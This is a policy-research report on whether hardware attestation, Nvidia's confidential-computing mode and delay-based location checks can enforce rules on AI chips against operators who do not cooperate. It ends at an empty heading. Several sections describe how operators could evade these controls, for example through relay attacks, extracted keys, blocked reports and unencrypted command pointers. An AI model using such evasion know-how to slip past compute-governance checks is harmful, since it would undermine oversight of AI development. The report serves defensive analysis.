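# Hardware attestation for enforcing conditions on AI compute without the operator's cooperation

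## What does it mean to enforce a condition on a chip whose operator does not help?

Hardware attestation is a technique by which a computer chip signs a statement of which chip it is, which firmware it started with, and which software it has loaded. Someone far away can check the signature instead of taking the word of whoever runs the machine. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that Google already uses attestation to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that makers of multiplayer games use it against cheats. Policy researchers now ask whether it could also enforce rules on AI data centres, such as a rule that powerful chips stay in a given country or that nobody trains a model above a certain size on them. The question becomes hard when the operator does not want to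 help. The operator is whoever runs the machines and controls their software and premises, and may or may not own the chips or develop the AI.

### Why bind a chip after the sale

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for governing AI through its hardware because chips, unlike freely copied data and algorithms, are physical objects that one party can keep from another, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. They add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

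A regulator may want to know how much computation went into a model because the law attaches duties to the amount. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A government that restricts exports worries that the buyer may resell the chips or lend them to someone else. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American export controls assume an ability to verify who uses a chip after the sale, and for what, but do not provide it. Chip companies have a similar commercial problem, since some customers have bought gaming chips in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Two states that agree to limit AI development each have to fear that the other is cheating, and both have a reason to race if neither can check.

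Any of these parties could ask for the operator's records, since data centres already log chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing, but the operator writes those logs and an outsider cannot tell an accurate one from a careful forgery. Whoever controls the host software can delete entries, and users can reset the activity counters, built for debugging, on today's AI chips. The more valuable the forbidden activity, the more reason the operator has to forge the logs. Existing rules still rely on such figures. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (revoked in January 2025) and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found that none has an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report.

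### Attestation in five steps

Suppose a verifier wants to check whether a distant server has loaded an approved program P on top of approved firmware F and an approved operating-system kernel K. The procedure below follows the general scheme in *RFC 9334*, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

1. During manufacture, the chip's maker fuses a secret key into the silicon, different for every chip, and issues a certificate that vouches for it. (In practice the fused key usually certifies further keys, which do the signing.) Anyone with the maker's public certificate can then recognise that chip's signature.
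2. When the power comes on, the chip measures what it loads. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes beyond recognition if a single bit of the input changes. Code in read-only memory hashes F before running it, F hashes K, and K hashes P. The hardware folds each result into a register that software can add to but not overwrite. Starting from r₀ = 0, it computes r₁ = H(r₀, H(F)), then r₂ = H(r₁, H(K)), then r₃ = H(r₂, H(P)). The last value depends on every component and on their order. A doctored kernel cannot erase its own trace, because its hash went into the register before it ran. Engineers call this measured boot.
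3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs r₃ and the nonce together and returns the signed report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and r₃ against the value it worked out beforehand from the approved F, K and P. One altered bit in any of the three programs makes the comparison fail.

Attestation depends heavily on the nonce. *Remote Attestation*, a review of the field (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), describes how, without a nonce, an attacker can obtain a report while the device is still clean, infect the device, and hand over the old report when the verifier asks.

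If all five steps succeed, they establish that this particular chip loaded F, K and P and signed the report after the nonce went out. They do not establish that P is a good program, so someone has to have read and approved it. They also do not show that the machine is still in the same state a moment later, a limit that Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge.

The chain of measurements starts with read-only code that nothing measures, and nothing inside the chip can show that the fused key is secret. The verifier accepts this starting point, called the root of trust, because the manufacturer vouches for it. Attestation therefore requires trusting the chipmaker instead of the operator. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this the hardest part to accept, because anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce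 valid reports without having the chip.

### Whom the hardware was built to protect

A signed fingerprint of a program gives little assurance if the operator can change the program while it runs. Chipmakers therefore combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose code and memory the hardware shields from the machine's other software, including the operator's. Recent TEEs can enclose an entire virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer), and Nvidia has brought TEEs to its AI chips.

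The market for hardware attestation is confidential computing, in which a tenant rents machines from an operator it does not fully trust. For example, a hospital may want to analyse patient records on a cloud company's servers without letting the company read them. It asks for an attestation, checks it, and only then sends the records. The arrangement works partly because the tenant can withhold its data if the check fails, and the operator wants the tenant's money, so it has good reason to keep the attestation system working.

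Most of this no longer applies when a regulator takes the tenant's place. The operator is now under suspicion, and the tenant may be too, if it is an AI developer that has rented the chips for a forbidden training run. Sometimes the operator and the developer are the same company. Neither the operator nor the developer has its own reason to request a report. The shielding also hides the protected work from the regulator, as it did from the cloud company, unless the software inside has a function for reporting it.

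The attacker may also be the chip's own operator, who has physical access to it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a threat model in which users may be the attackers, and they judge that existing TEEs lack the physical security to deal with untrusted operators whom nobody inspects. CNAS reached a similar view of commercial products, which are not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Academic protocols mostly assume that there is no such attacker, and Banks and colleagues list this among the field's common assumptions. Much of the confidence in attestation therefore comes from settings that exclude attacks by an operator with physical access.

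### What a rule can be about

The literature tends to sort proposals by mechanism. Ansari, for example, lists twenty under monitoring, verification and enforcement. This section sorts conditions by what they require, which is more useful for judging what a signed report can settle. The five kinds below are a working division, not a standard one.

| Condition | Example | What the verifier needs besides a hash of the program |
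|---|---|---|
| Place | The chip stays out of countries under export control | A bound on the chip's distance from known points |
| Party | Only a named company uses the chip | A register linking chips to owners, and proof of who the user is |
| Software or model | The chip serves one approved model | A hash that also covers the model's weights, the numbers learned in training |
| Quantity | No training run exceeds a set number of operations | A meter that the operator cannot reset, and a total across chips |
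| Kind of work | The chip answers users' requests but trains nothing | A way to tell the two apart, or a program capable of only one |

Only the condition on software or model is close to what attestation provides by itself. The conditions on place and party concern facts outside the chip. Those on quantity and kind of work concern what the chip does over hours and weeks, whereas a measurement taken at boot records only what the chip loaded at startup. Using attestation to enforce any of these four conditions therefore requires an additional mechanism, which needs as much protection from the operator as the signing key does.

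### Evidence and enforcement

An attestation report provides information but does not restrict the chip, so a chip that fails the comparison in step five keeps computing as fast as before. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier's verdict goes to a "relying party", which may be the same organisation as the verifier. The relying party decides how to respond, for instance by letting the machine onto a network or releasing the key that decrypts a model. This enforces a condition only if someone else controls something the operator wants. An operator who already has the chips, the electricity and the model may need nothing further from anyone else, except perhaps the next shipment of chips.

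The alternative is to build the sanction into the hardware. CNAS distinguishes "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licenses", which a chip would need to keep working and which a regulator or manufacturer could decline to renew. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more drastic design in which thousands of small security blocks, spread through an AI chip, can halt its work when authorisation lapses.

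Whether a check enforces a condition does not depend on when it takes place. An admission check happens once, before a job starts, and the start depends on it. An execution check happens repeatedly or continuously while the job runs. Either kind can enforce a condition or only supply evidence. Measured boot, for example, records what loads at the start and lets all of it run, while secure boot refuses to start firmware that lacks a valid signature. During the job, a protected meter could send out a signed count of operations every hour, but this would only supply evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe an execution check that enforces a condition by using a watchdog timer in protected hardware, which forces the machine to reboot unless the timer keeps receiving fresh attestation results. Its purpose is to rescue devices from malware that blocks updates, but the principle also matters for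 AI chips because the reboot happens when results stop arriving, without any action by the operator.

When to check depends partly on the condition. An admission check can establish which model a server has loaded, but because it happens before a training run starts, it cannot establish how many operations the run will use unless the permission expires after a fixed amount of work.

### How an operator can fail to help

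This report distinguishes three degrees of non-cooperation (again its own division, not one taken from the literature). An indifferent operator leaves the machines as they came from the factory, installs no special software and answers no letters. A refusing operator switches off whatever checks it can and blocks messages between chip and verifier. A tampering operator alters software or hardware so that reports become false or restraints stop working.

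If the operator is indifferent, a mechanism has to work by default. If the operator refuses to cooperate, evidence suffers more than enforcement. According to Banks and colleagues, most attestation protocols treat a device that does not answer as compromised. That inference is reasonable, but the operator's chips keep running, and the verifier has only a suspicion instead of a report. Tampering, by contrast, casts doubt on the reports that do arrive.

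Published threat models usually classify adversaries by who they are and what resources they have. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. A firm will mostly look for logical flaws, such as weakly protected firmware, or disguise its workloads. A non-state group can buy equipment to disturb a chip's voltage at a chosen moment or infer its keys from its power consumption. A state can edit the silicon in a laboratory or, more seriously, plant a back door at the factory. CNAS instead distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, which differ in how much attackers will spend and how much they care about being discovered.

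Neither scale matches the three degrees exactly. A state may do no more than unplug a network cable, and a small company may rewrite firmware. Refusal is visible, at least as an unexplained lack of response, so it suits an operator who does not fear being caught. Tampering suits an operator who does fear being caught, because it can look like perfect compliance if it works. A scheme that works against one of these operators may be of little use against the other.

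### A data centre to test the checks on

A data centre might have 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Its operator has permission to serve one approved model, which means running it to answer users' requests, but may not put 10^24 operations into training. These conditions restrict the software, the kind of work and the amount of computation.

The figures come from a rough calculation by Gloria Z, who took the threshold from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. The threshold is illustrative. The EU's threshold is ten times higher, and the reporting threshold in the revoked American order was a hundred times higher.

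At full speed, the whole centre performs 10^19 operations a second and would reach the limit in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. One per cent of its capacity, whether a hundred chips or a hundredth of every chip's time, would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. A single chip would need about 32 years. Real training runs fall short of full speed, so the true times are longer, and at the EU's threshold each would be ten times as long. So for the limit in the example, a verifier can tolerate losing track of one chip, but not of one in every hundred.

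## What can an AI chip prove about itself today?

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU on the market with a trusted execution environment. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips most AI developers use. The H100 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the company has kept the feature in the two generations since, Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia publishes overviews of this confidential mode but few specifications, and most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) therefore reconstructed how the mode works from outside. They modified the open parts of Nvidia's drivers on a server with eight H100s, recorded the traffic between the drivers and one chip, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Some of their account is still inference. For example, an Nvidia talk and the company's patents differ on which of the GPU's security processors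 handles attestation. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, because both candidates are inside the trusted part of the chip.

### From the fused key to a working GPU

The GPU forms a TEE only together with a confidential virtual machine, which the server's main processor (the CPU) shields from the operator using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology. With the mode switched on, startup goes roughly as follows.

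1. The chip already holds its fused secret, which Nvidia calls the device identity key. Only one security processor on the GPU can read it.
2. After a reset, the GPU's security processors start in a fixed order. Each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it, so an operator who writes altered firmware to the board ends up with a GPU that will not start it. Some boards carry an extra security chip that checks the first stage a second time.
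3. Nvidia's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, opens an encrypted session with the GPU through a standard handshake called SPDM. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive separate keys from it for each kind of traffic, 44 of them on an H100. A firewall also closes most of the registers through which the host would normally control the GPU.
4. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware therefore leads to a different key. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key.
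5. Verifier software inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. Those for the attestation key and the device come from the GPU, and the other three, which lead up through the chip's model to Nvidia's root certificate, come from the driver. The verifier throws away the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root to match a false chain. It then asks an Nvidia server whether anyone has revoked the certificates.
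6. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the board's firmware.
7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of permitted hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
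8. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into its READY state. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper on the subject, ordinary GPU programs can run only after attestation has succeeded.

Gu and colleagues studied Hopper GPUs, but Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the verification procedure for a single Blackwell GPU as identical, including the contents of the result.

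In the previous section's illustration of RFC 9334, the verifier worked out the expected hash from programs that someone had read and approved. Nobody outside Nvidia can do that for its closed firmware. The comparison in step 7 confirms that the GPU runs firmware that Nvidia published, but a verifier has to take Nvidia's word for what the firmware does.

### How much depends on Nvidia

The revocation lookup in step 5 and the download of reference hashes in step 7 need Nvidia's online services. Nvidia also runs a remote attestation service that does the whole comparison for the customer. Secure boot, the derivation of the attestation key and the signing of the report all happen on the chip and need no network connection. A verifier that had saved the reference hashes could also check a report offline, but it would miss any recent revocation.

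A government that relied on these reports would depend on Nvidia to install the secret key, sign the firmware, publish the hashes that count as correct, and decide which certificates to revoke. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) says that TEEs are faster and easier to deploy than purely cryptographic protections, but that their security is harder to prove rigorously.

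In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, revoking a chip's certificate affects only verifiers who look it up, and each verifier draws its own conclusion from the result. Nothing in the procedure lets Nvidia, or a government with influence over Nvidia, disable the chip by revoking its certificate.

The READY state does stop work. Nvidia explains in its operations guide that the driver uses this setting to track whether the system has passed attestation. If the setting later returns to zero, the driver fails to load until the entire virtual machine is reset. But the driver runs inside the virtual machine, and the machine's user decides when to declare the GPU ready. This arrangement suits a hospital that wants protection from a doubtful GPU. It seems unlikely to hold back an AI developer planning a forbidden training run, because the developer would control the setting, unless somebody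 else has fixed which software runs in the virtual machine and can check that it is still in place.

### What the GPU's report leaves out

A valid report shows that a particular, genuine Nvidia GPU started with firmware and settings on Nvidia's list. It does not show which model the GPU is running, how many operations it has performed or who is using it. The 64 records describe the GPU itself, and the user's programs and data arrive later, through the encrypted session that Nvidia designed to keep them private.

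Suppose the data centre from the previous section, which is permitted to serve one approved model, uses one server to answer users' requests with that model and another to train a forbidden one. If both servers have the same hardware, firmware and settings, their GPU reports will list the same measurements and differ only in the chips' identities, the nonces and the signatures. A verifier who saw only these reports could not tell which server was breaking the rule.

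The device's identity still helps somewhat with the other conditions. A register could link each device certificate to an owner, and location software can use the signed identity to show which chip it has located.

### Joining the GPU's report to the CPU's

The CPU supplies part of what the GPU's report lacks. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU measures the software it loads and signs a report, with a certificate chain that leads to Intel or AMD. A verifier that knows the expected hash of the virtual machine's image can tell which operating system, driver and serving program were present at launch. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), a post on the company's technical blog, says the remote attestation service takes both reports in a single bundle. Once they pass, the customer can send secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, into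 the virtual machine. The post calls this exchange "typically a one-time startup event", so it is an admission check in this report's terms.

Two valid reports are not enough, because they may come from different machines. An operator could start the approved virtual machine on server A, pass the verifier's nonce to a clean GPU in server B, and hand in A's CPU report with B's GPU report. Both signatures would be genuine and both reports fresh, while a third GPU did the work. Engineers call this a relay attack. (In a substitution attack, the operator swaps one component for another after the check.)

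The defence is to tie each report to the other. The verifier software in step 5 is part of the virtual machine, so the CPU's measurement can cover it. If that software sends no work until the GPU has passed, a correct CPU report implies that the GPU check will take place. The GPU that signs the report must also hold the keys to the encrypted session. The operator then gains nothing by relaying messages to a GPU in another server, since only that GPU can decrypt the work. This is manageable with one CPU and one GPU but harder with many components. In the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, two Nvidia engineers listed binding separate components into trusted subsystems, to prevent relay and substitution, among the unsolved problems (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They also mentioned inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

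The arrangement also inherits every weakness of the CPU's TEE. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too, and they cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's technologies. Some of these flaws can be exploited with software access alone, without the tools and physical access an operator might have.

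The CPU and GPU exchange data through buffers in ordinary memory, which the operator can read and write. Gu and colleagues examined six routes for this traffic and found that the important contents were generally encrypted or signed, but some of the bookkeeping was not. For example, on the route that carries the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor, the pointers that mark the next command to read or write were unencrypted. An operator could find them by searching memory for a page whose first entry is its own address. Gu and colleagues think an attacker might reorder, repeat or skip commands by changing the pointers, but not alter what a command contains. They could not assess the route that carries users' own programs, because that software is closed.

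None of this amounts to a forged attestation, and the researchers reported their findings to Nvidia before publication. Still, an operator who wants to evade a rule is in the same position as the untrusted host in their threat model. It is also unclear whether the firewall blocks everything it should. When the researchers read the GPU's entire register space in confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, as intended, but 1,042 fields still returned a value, and Nvidia has not published what all of them are for.

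### A setting in the operator's hands

Everything so far assumes that confidential mode is on, but the host controls that setting. An administrator changes it with Nvidia's tools, the GPU can store it in a small memory chip on the board, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The hardware doesn't require an operator to turn the mode on, and the GPU will run the same models with it off, usually a little faster.

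Because changing the mode requires a reset, a job that has already started has some protection. Resetting the GPU destroys the session keys and wipes the protected memory, so an operator cannot turn confidential mode off during a job and continue that job. The operator can only kill the job and start another one without protection. For Nvidia's reference design for running confidential containers (packaged applications), Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* also requires the administrator to put all the GPUs on a host into confidential mode and assign them to a single virtual machine. However, that is a condition for technical support, and it does not cover other servers.

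The mode also doesn't guarantee that anything will keep running. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial of service outside its scope, including cases where a malicious host cuts off the virtual machine's network access or the GPU's power. This exclusion is reasonable in the cloud, because a provider that cuts off its customers will soon lose them. It is a bigger problem for a regulator, because an operator who blocks the network can also stop an attestation report from leaving the building, and Nvidia's design doesn't protect against that.

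Confidential mode also makes it harder for a regulator to count operations. It disables the GPU's performance counters, which developers use to see how their programs spend time and which might otherwise serve as the basis for a usage meter. Nvidia blocks them because a snooping operator could use them to infer what a tenant's program is doing. A separate development mode keeps the encryption but unblocks the counters, which gives up some of the tenant's privacy. Confidential mode also removes the fine-grained timers for events on the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the usual function for measuring elapsed time could return negative numbers.

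They could still read a global clock on the GPU, along with its power draw and utilisation, but these coarse readings can mislead. After earlier programs left one GPU in a bad state, it showed 100% utilisation while doing less work than normal and drawing more power. They treat this as an artefact to clear with a reboot, but anyone who estimated computation from utilisation alone would have overestimated it.

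### What it costs to leave the mode on

A rule requiring confidential mode would meet less resistance if the mode had little effect on performance. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, measured that effect on one server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs. They ran each workload once with the protection and once without it, using the same machine, disks and model files. The protection combined the GPU's confidential setting with the CPU's shielding of the virtual machine.

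| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, with adapted software | under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Serving a small model on one GPU, with software as shipped | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | about 10 to 13% |

The range is wide because the mode slows communication but hardly slows the arithmetic. Each instruction from the CPU to start a piece of work on the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel, and the time this takes rose from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test with a language model, the CPU sent about 185 such instructions for every step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions into one package avoids most of this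 delay. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The figure of 34 to 39% had a different cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token (a word or fragment of a word) back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss by moving the copying to a separate thread, but they report that this change was not yet standard in the main serving programs by June 2026. An operator who turned on confidential mode without making the change could therefore still lose a third of a server's output, and could fairly object to a rule that required the mode.

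GPUs constantly exchange results during training, and encryption cut the bandwidth of the links between them by 10 to 18%. Software can do little about that. The headline range for training also leaves out the worst case in the study, a model trained with 8-bit arithmetic, whose steps took 24% longer. Arithmetic is faster at 8 bits, so communication takes up more of each step.

Nvidia reports losses of similar size for serving. Its blog post advertises performance of up to 98% of normal, and the table in the post shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the load, for a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300. The independent study tested only one host, and most of its results for the large model come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. Its favourable numbers also depend on fairly long answers. With short answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose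 to about 14%. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine, and they assumed that the mode was secure.

Even so, the results make objections based on overhead much weaker, at least for serving. At 3%, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose the equivalent of 300. An operator training models with as many chips would lose closer to 1,000 or more, so it would be harder to win support for a mandate.

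### From one GPU to a whole rack

Nvidia's confidential mode used to work with only one GPU at a time, as older descriptions of it say. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their server but could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine. In August 2025, Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* still described a mode with one GPU per virtual machine. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so the limit kept much of what a regulator would care about out of confidential mode.

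Nvidia first worked around it on Hopper with a compromise called Protected PCIe, which puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one virtual machine. Nvidia extended attestation to the switches as well as the GPUs. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but, for speed, leaves traffic among the GPUs unencrypted. On Blackwell, the links among the GPUs are encrypted too, and one confidential virtual machine can have up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on eight B200s show that this works for both training and serving.

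Eight chips are still few for the conditions at issue. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, as in the example, eight would need about four years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. A developer who wants to finish sooner has to connect many servers, and confidential mode on the Blackwell generation slows communication between them. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly and send the contents to a GPU in another server. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across to the other server's CPU and on to the second GPU, passing through the slow encrypted buffers. Asad and Grunseid describe the problem but do not measure the slowdown.

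They expect the remedy to be a standard called TDISP, which lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device and allow it to read the machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. TDISP needs support from the CPU, GPU, network card and operating system. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained the first parts of that support in version 6.19, in February 2026, when Nvidia's driver still used the buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

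The Rubin generation enlarges the protected unit instead. Its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which Nvidia describes as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported in June 2026 that the rack had entered production, with encryption across its high-speed links and hardware attestation. Nvidia says it will perform nearly as well as an unencrypted system, but the measurements on B200s do not test this claim because the links and processors are different.

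At the speed assumed in the example, 72 chips would reach 10^24 operations in a little over five months. Rubin's chips are faster, so a real rack would need less time. Beyond the single rack, Nertney and Gilson's abstract mentions a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing and the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. It also mentions out-of-band attestation, which means collecting reports by a route other than the virtual machine. That could matter a good deal to an outside verifier, who now depends on software inside the virtual machine to request the report and pass it on.

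Larger units would simplify a verifier's work. The 10,000 chips in the example make up 1,250 eight-chip servers, each with its own virtual machine and set of reports, but only about 140 racks of 72 chips. In either case, the verifier cannot tell from the reports whether the operator has other chips that never reported.

### Chips from other makers

All of this evidence concerns Nvidia. AMD appears mainly as a CPU maker, whose SEV technology can provide the confidential virtual machine that an Nvidia GPU joins. AMD and Intel have both designed extensions for admitting devices under TDISP. Because TDISP is a shared standard, another company's accelerator could in principle join a confidential virtual machine in the same way if its maker had built in an identity key, signed measurements and link encryption. Researchers have also built or proposed TEEs for other kinds of AI accelerator, and Gu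 and colleagues observe that the designers of these TEEs can generally change the hardware more freely than they could with commodity GPUs.

CNAS reported that Google uses attestation to check the chips in its own data centres. Google is both the operator and the verifier, so a regulator learns nothing unless Google opens the process to outsiders. The studies of Nvidia cannot show how far AMD's GPUs, Google's own AI chips or those of Chinese manufacturers can produce a report that a distrustful outsider could check.

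A verifier would need a different root certificate and set of reference hashes for each chipmaker, because Nvidia's work only for Nvidia's chips. Trust is also a problem between rival states. To check a Chinese chip this way, an American verifier would have to trust its manufacturer with the secret keys, the firmware, the list of correct hashes and revocation, and a Chinese verifier would have to trust Nvidia with the same things.

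## Can a chip prove where it is, and who requires it to?

A GPU's attestation report identifies the chip but not its location. Even so, governments and chipmakers are closer to enforcing a condition on location than any of the other four conditions. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use a tool that verifies where their chips are, and in the same week the US Congress came close to finalizing a law on the subject. Both were responding to the smuggling of chips to China, where the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has studied ways of locating chips.

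Location is also easier to check than most conditions because it changes slowly. An operator can swap one program for another in seconds, but moving servers to another country takes days, during which the chips sit idle. A verifier therefore misses little by checking a chip's location once a day.

### From delay to distance

GPS would be a poor way to verify a chip's location. Its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls, and an operator could easily fake them, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

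The leading proposal measures delay instead. A trusted computer at a known place, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number, as it does when it attests, and sends the result back. The landmark server times the round trip. If the reply arrives after a time t, and signals travel at speed v, then the chip's distance d can be no more than

d ≤ v × t / 2

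Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. A signal that makes a round trip to the chip in 10 milliseconds has 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by fibre, or 1,500 km at the full speed of light.

| Reply arrives after | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
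| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

Suppose an importer claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. A reply within 12 milliseconds rules Hainan out, since even at the speed of light the chip could be no more than 1,800 km from the server. If the reply takes 15 milliseconds, the limit is 1,500 km for a signal sent by fibre, but 2,250 km for one travelling at the speed of light. Microwave links come close to that speed, so a cautious verifier would use the larger figure, which doesn't rule Hainan out.

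Real networks are slower than either limit because cables take detours, routers hold up traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre estimate, so these delays, and any the operator adds on purpose, make the chip look farther away than it is. The operator cannot make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, needs at least 25 milliseconds to answer, however good its connection.

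The signature ties this measurement to a particular chip. Without it, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in place of a GPU in Shanghai. Because only the GPU can sign the reply, the computer would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the answer, and the landmark server would detect the delay.

A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a chip in China or from one in Malaysia with a congested connection. Adding landmark servers narrows the location, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighbouring data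 centres apart.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the chips stay where they are supposed to be. The example data centre of 10,000 chips could likewise train a forbidden model and still pass every location check.

### Trials, and the problem of stolen keys

Transformer reports that researchers successfully demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100 GPUs, using servers in Google's commercial cloud as landmarks. This suggests that a verifier could rent much of the network it needs instead of building it.

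The demonstration doesn't show whether the method would work against an operator who is trying to cheat. Someone who extracted a chip's key could leave the key on a small computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. The computer would still reply quickly and with genuine signatures. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes to address this by recognising each GPU from its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, the prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

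It is unclear how well the method would work on a large fleet. If it failed to recognise one GPU in a thousand, one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 100 false alarms. For now, a location check can be trusted about as far as the chip's key can be trusted to stay secret.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built location checking into Fleet Intelligence, a free service. Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, mainly to help operators look after their machines, and called it "opt-in" in the title of its blog post. According to Nvidia's later technical introduction, the operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. The agent streams readings, including the GPUs' power draw, temperature, utilisation and errors, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that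 customers can check what it collects.

The agent also checks the GPUs with Nvidia's remote attestation service, daily or on demand. These checks work only on the Blackwell and Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence monitors older Hopper chips, such as the H100, without attestation, so it has no signed proof that a reading comes from the chip in question.

Nvidia's introduction is much less clear about location. It mentions "compute zones", groups of servers the operator has enrolled at the same site, but does not explain how the service would confirm that a site is where the operator says it is. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025, citing an Nvidia official, that the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

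How much an outside verifier can trust the measured delay depends on which end of the connection does the timing. If Nvidia's server times a reply that the GPU has signed, the operator can only make the chip look farther away. If the agent does the timing, the operator can alter it to report any delay. A smuggler has a reason to do that, unlike a customer who wants to keep track of its own machines.

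Participation became less voluntary in November 2026. Drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" (neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs). Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

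Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement included no start date, no list of the chips covered and no consequence for an operator that declines. The 100,000 GPUs are also few compared with the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled in two years. Most of those 100,000 presumably belong to operators who chose to install the software, who are not the ones regulators worry about most.

### When a chip does not answer

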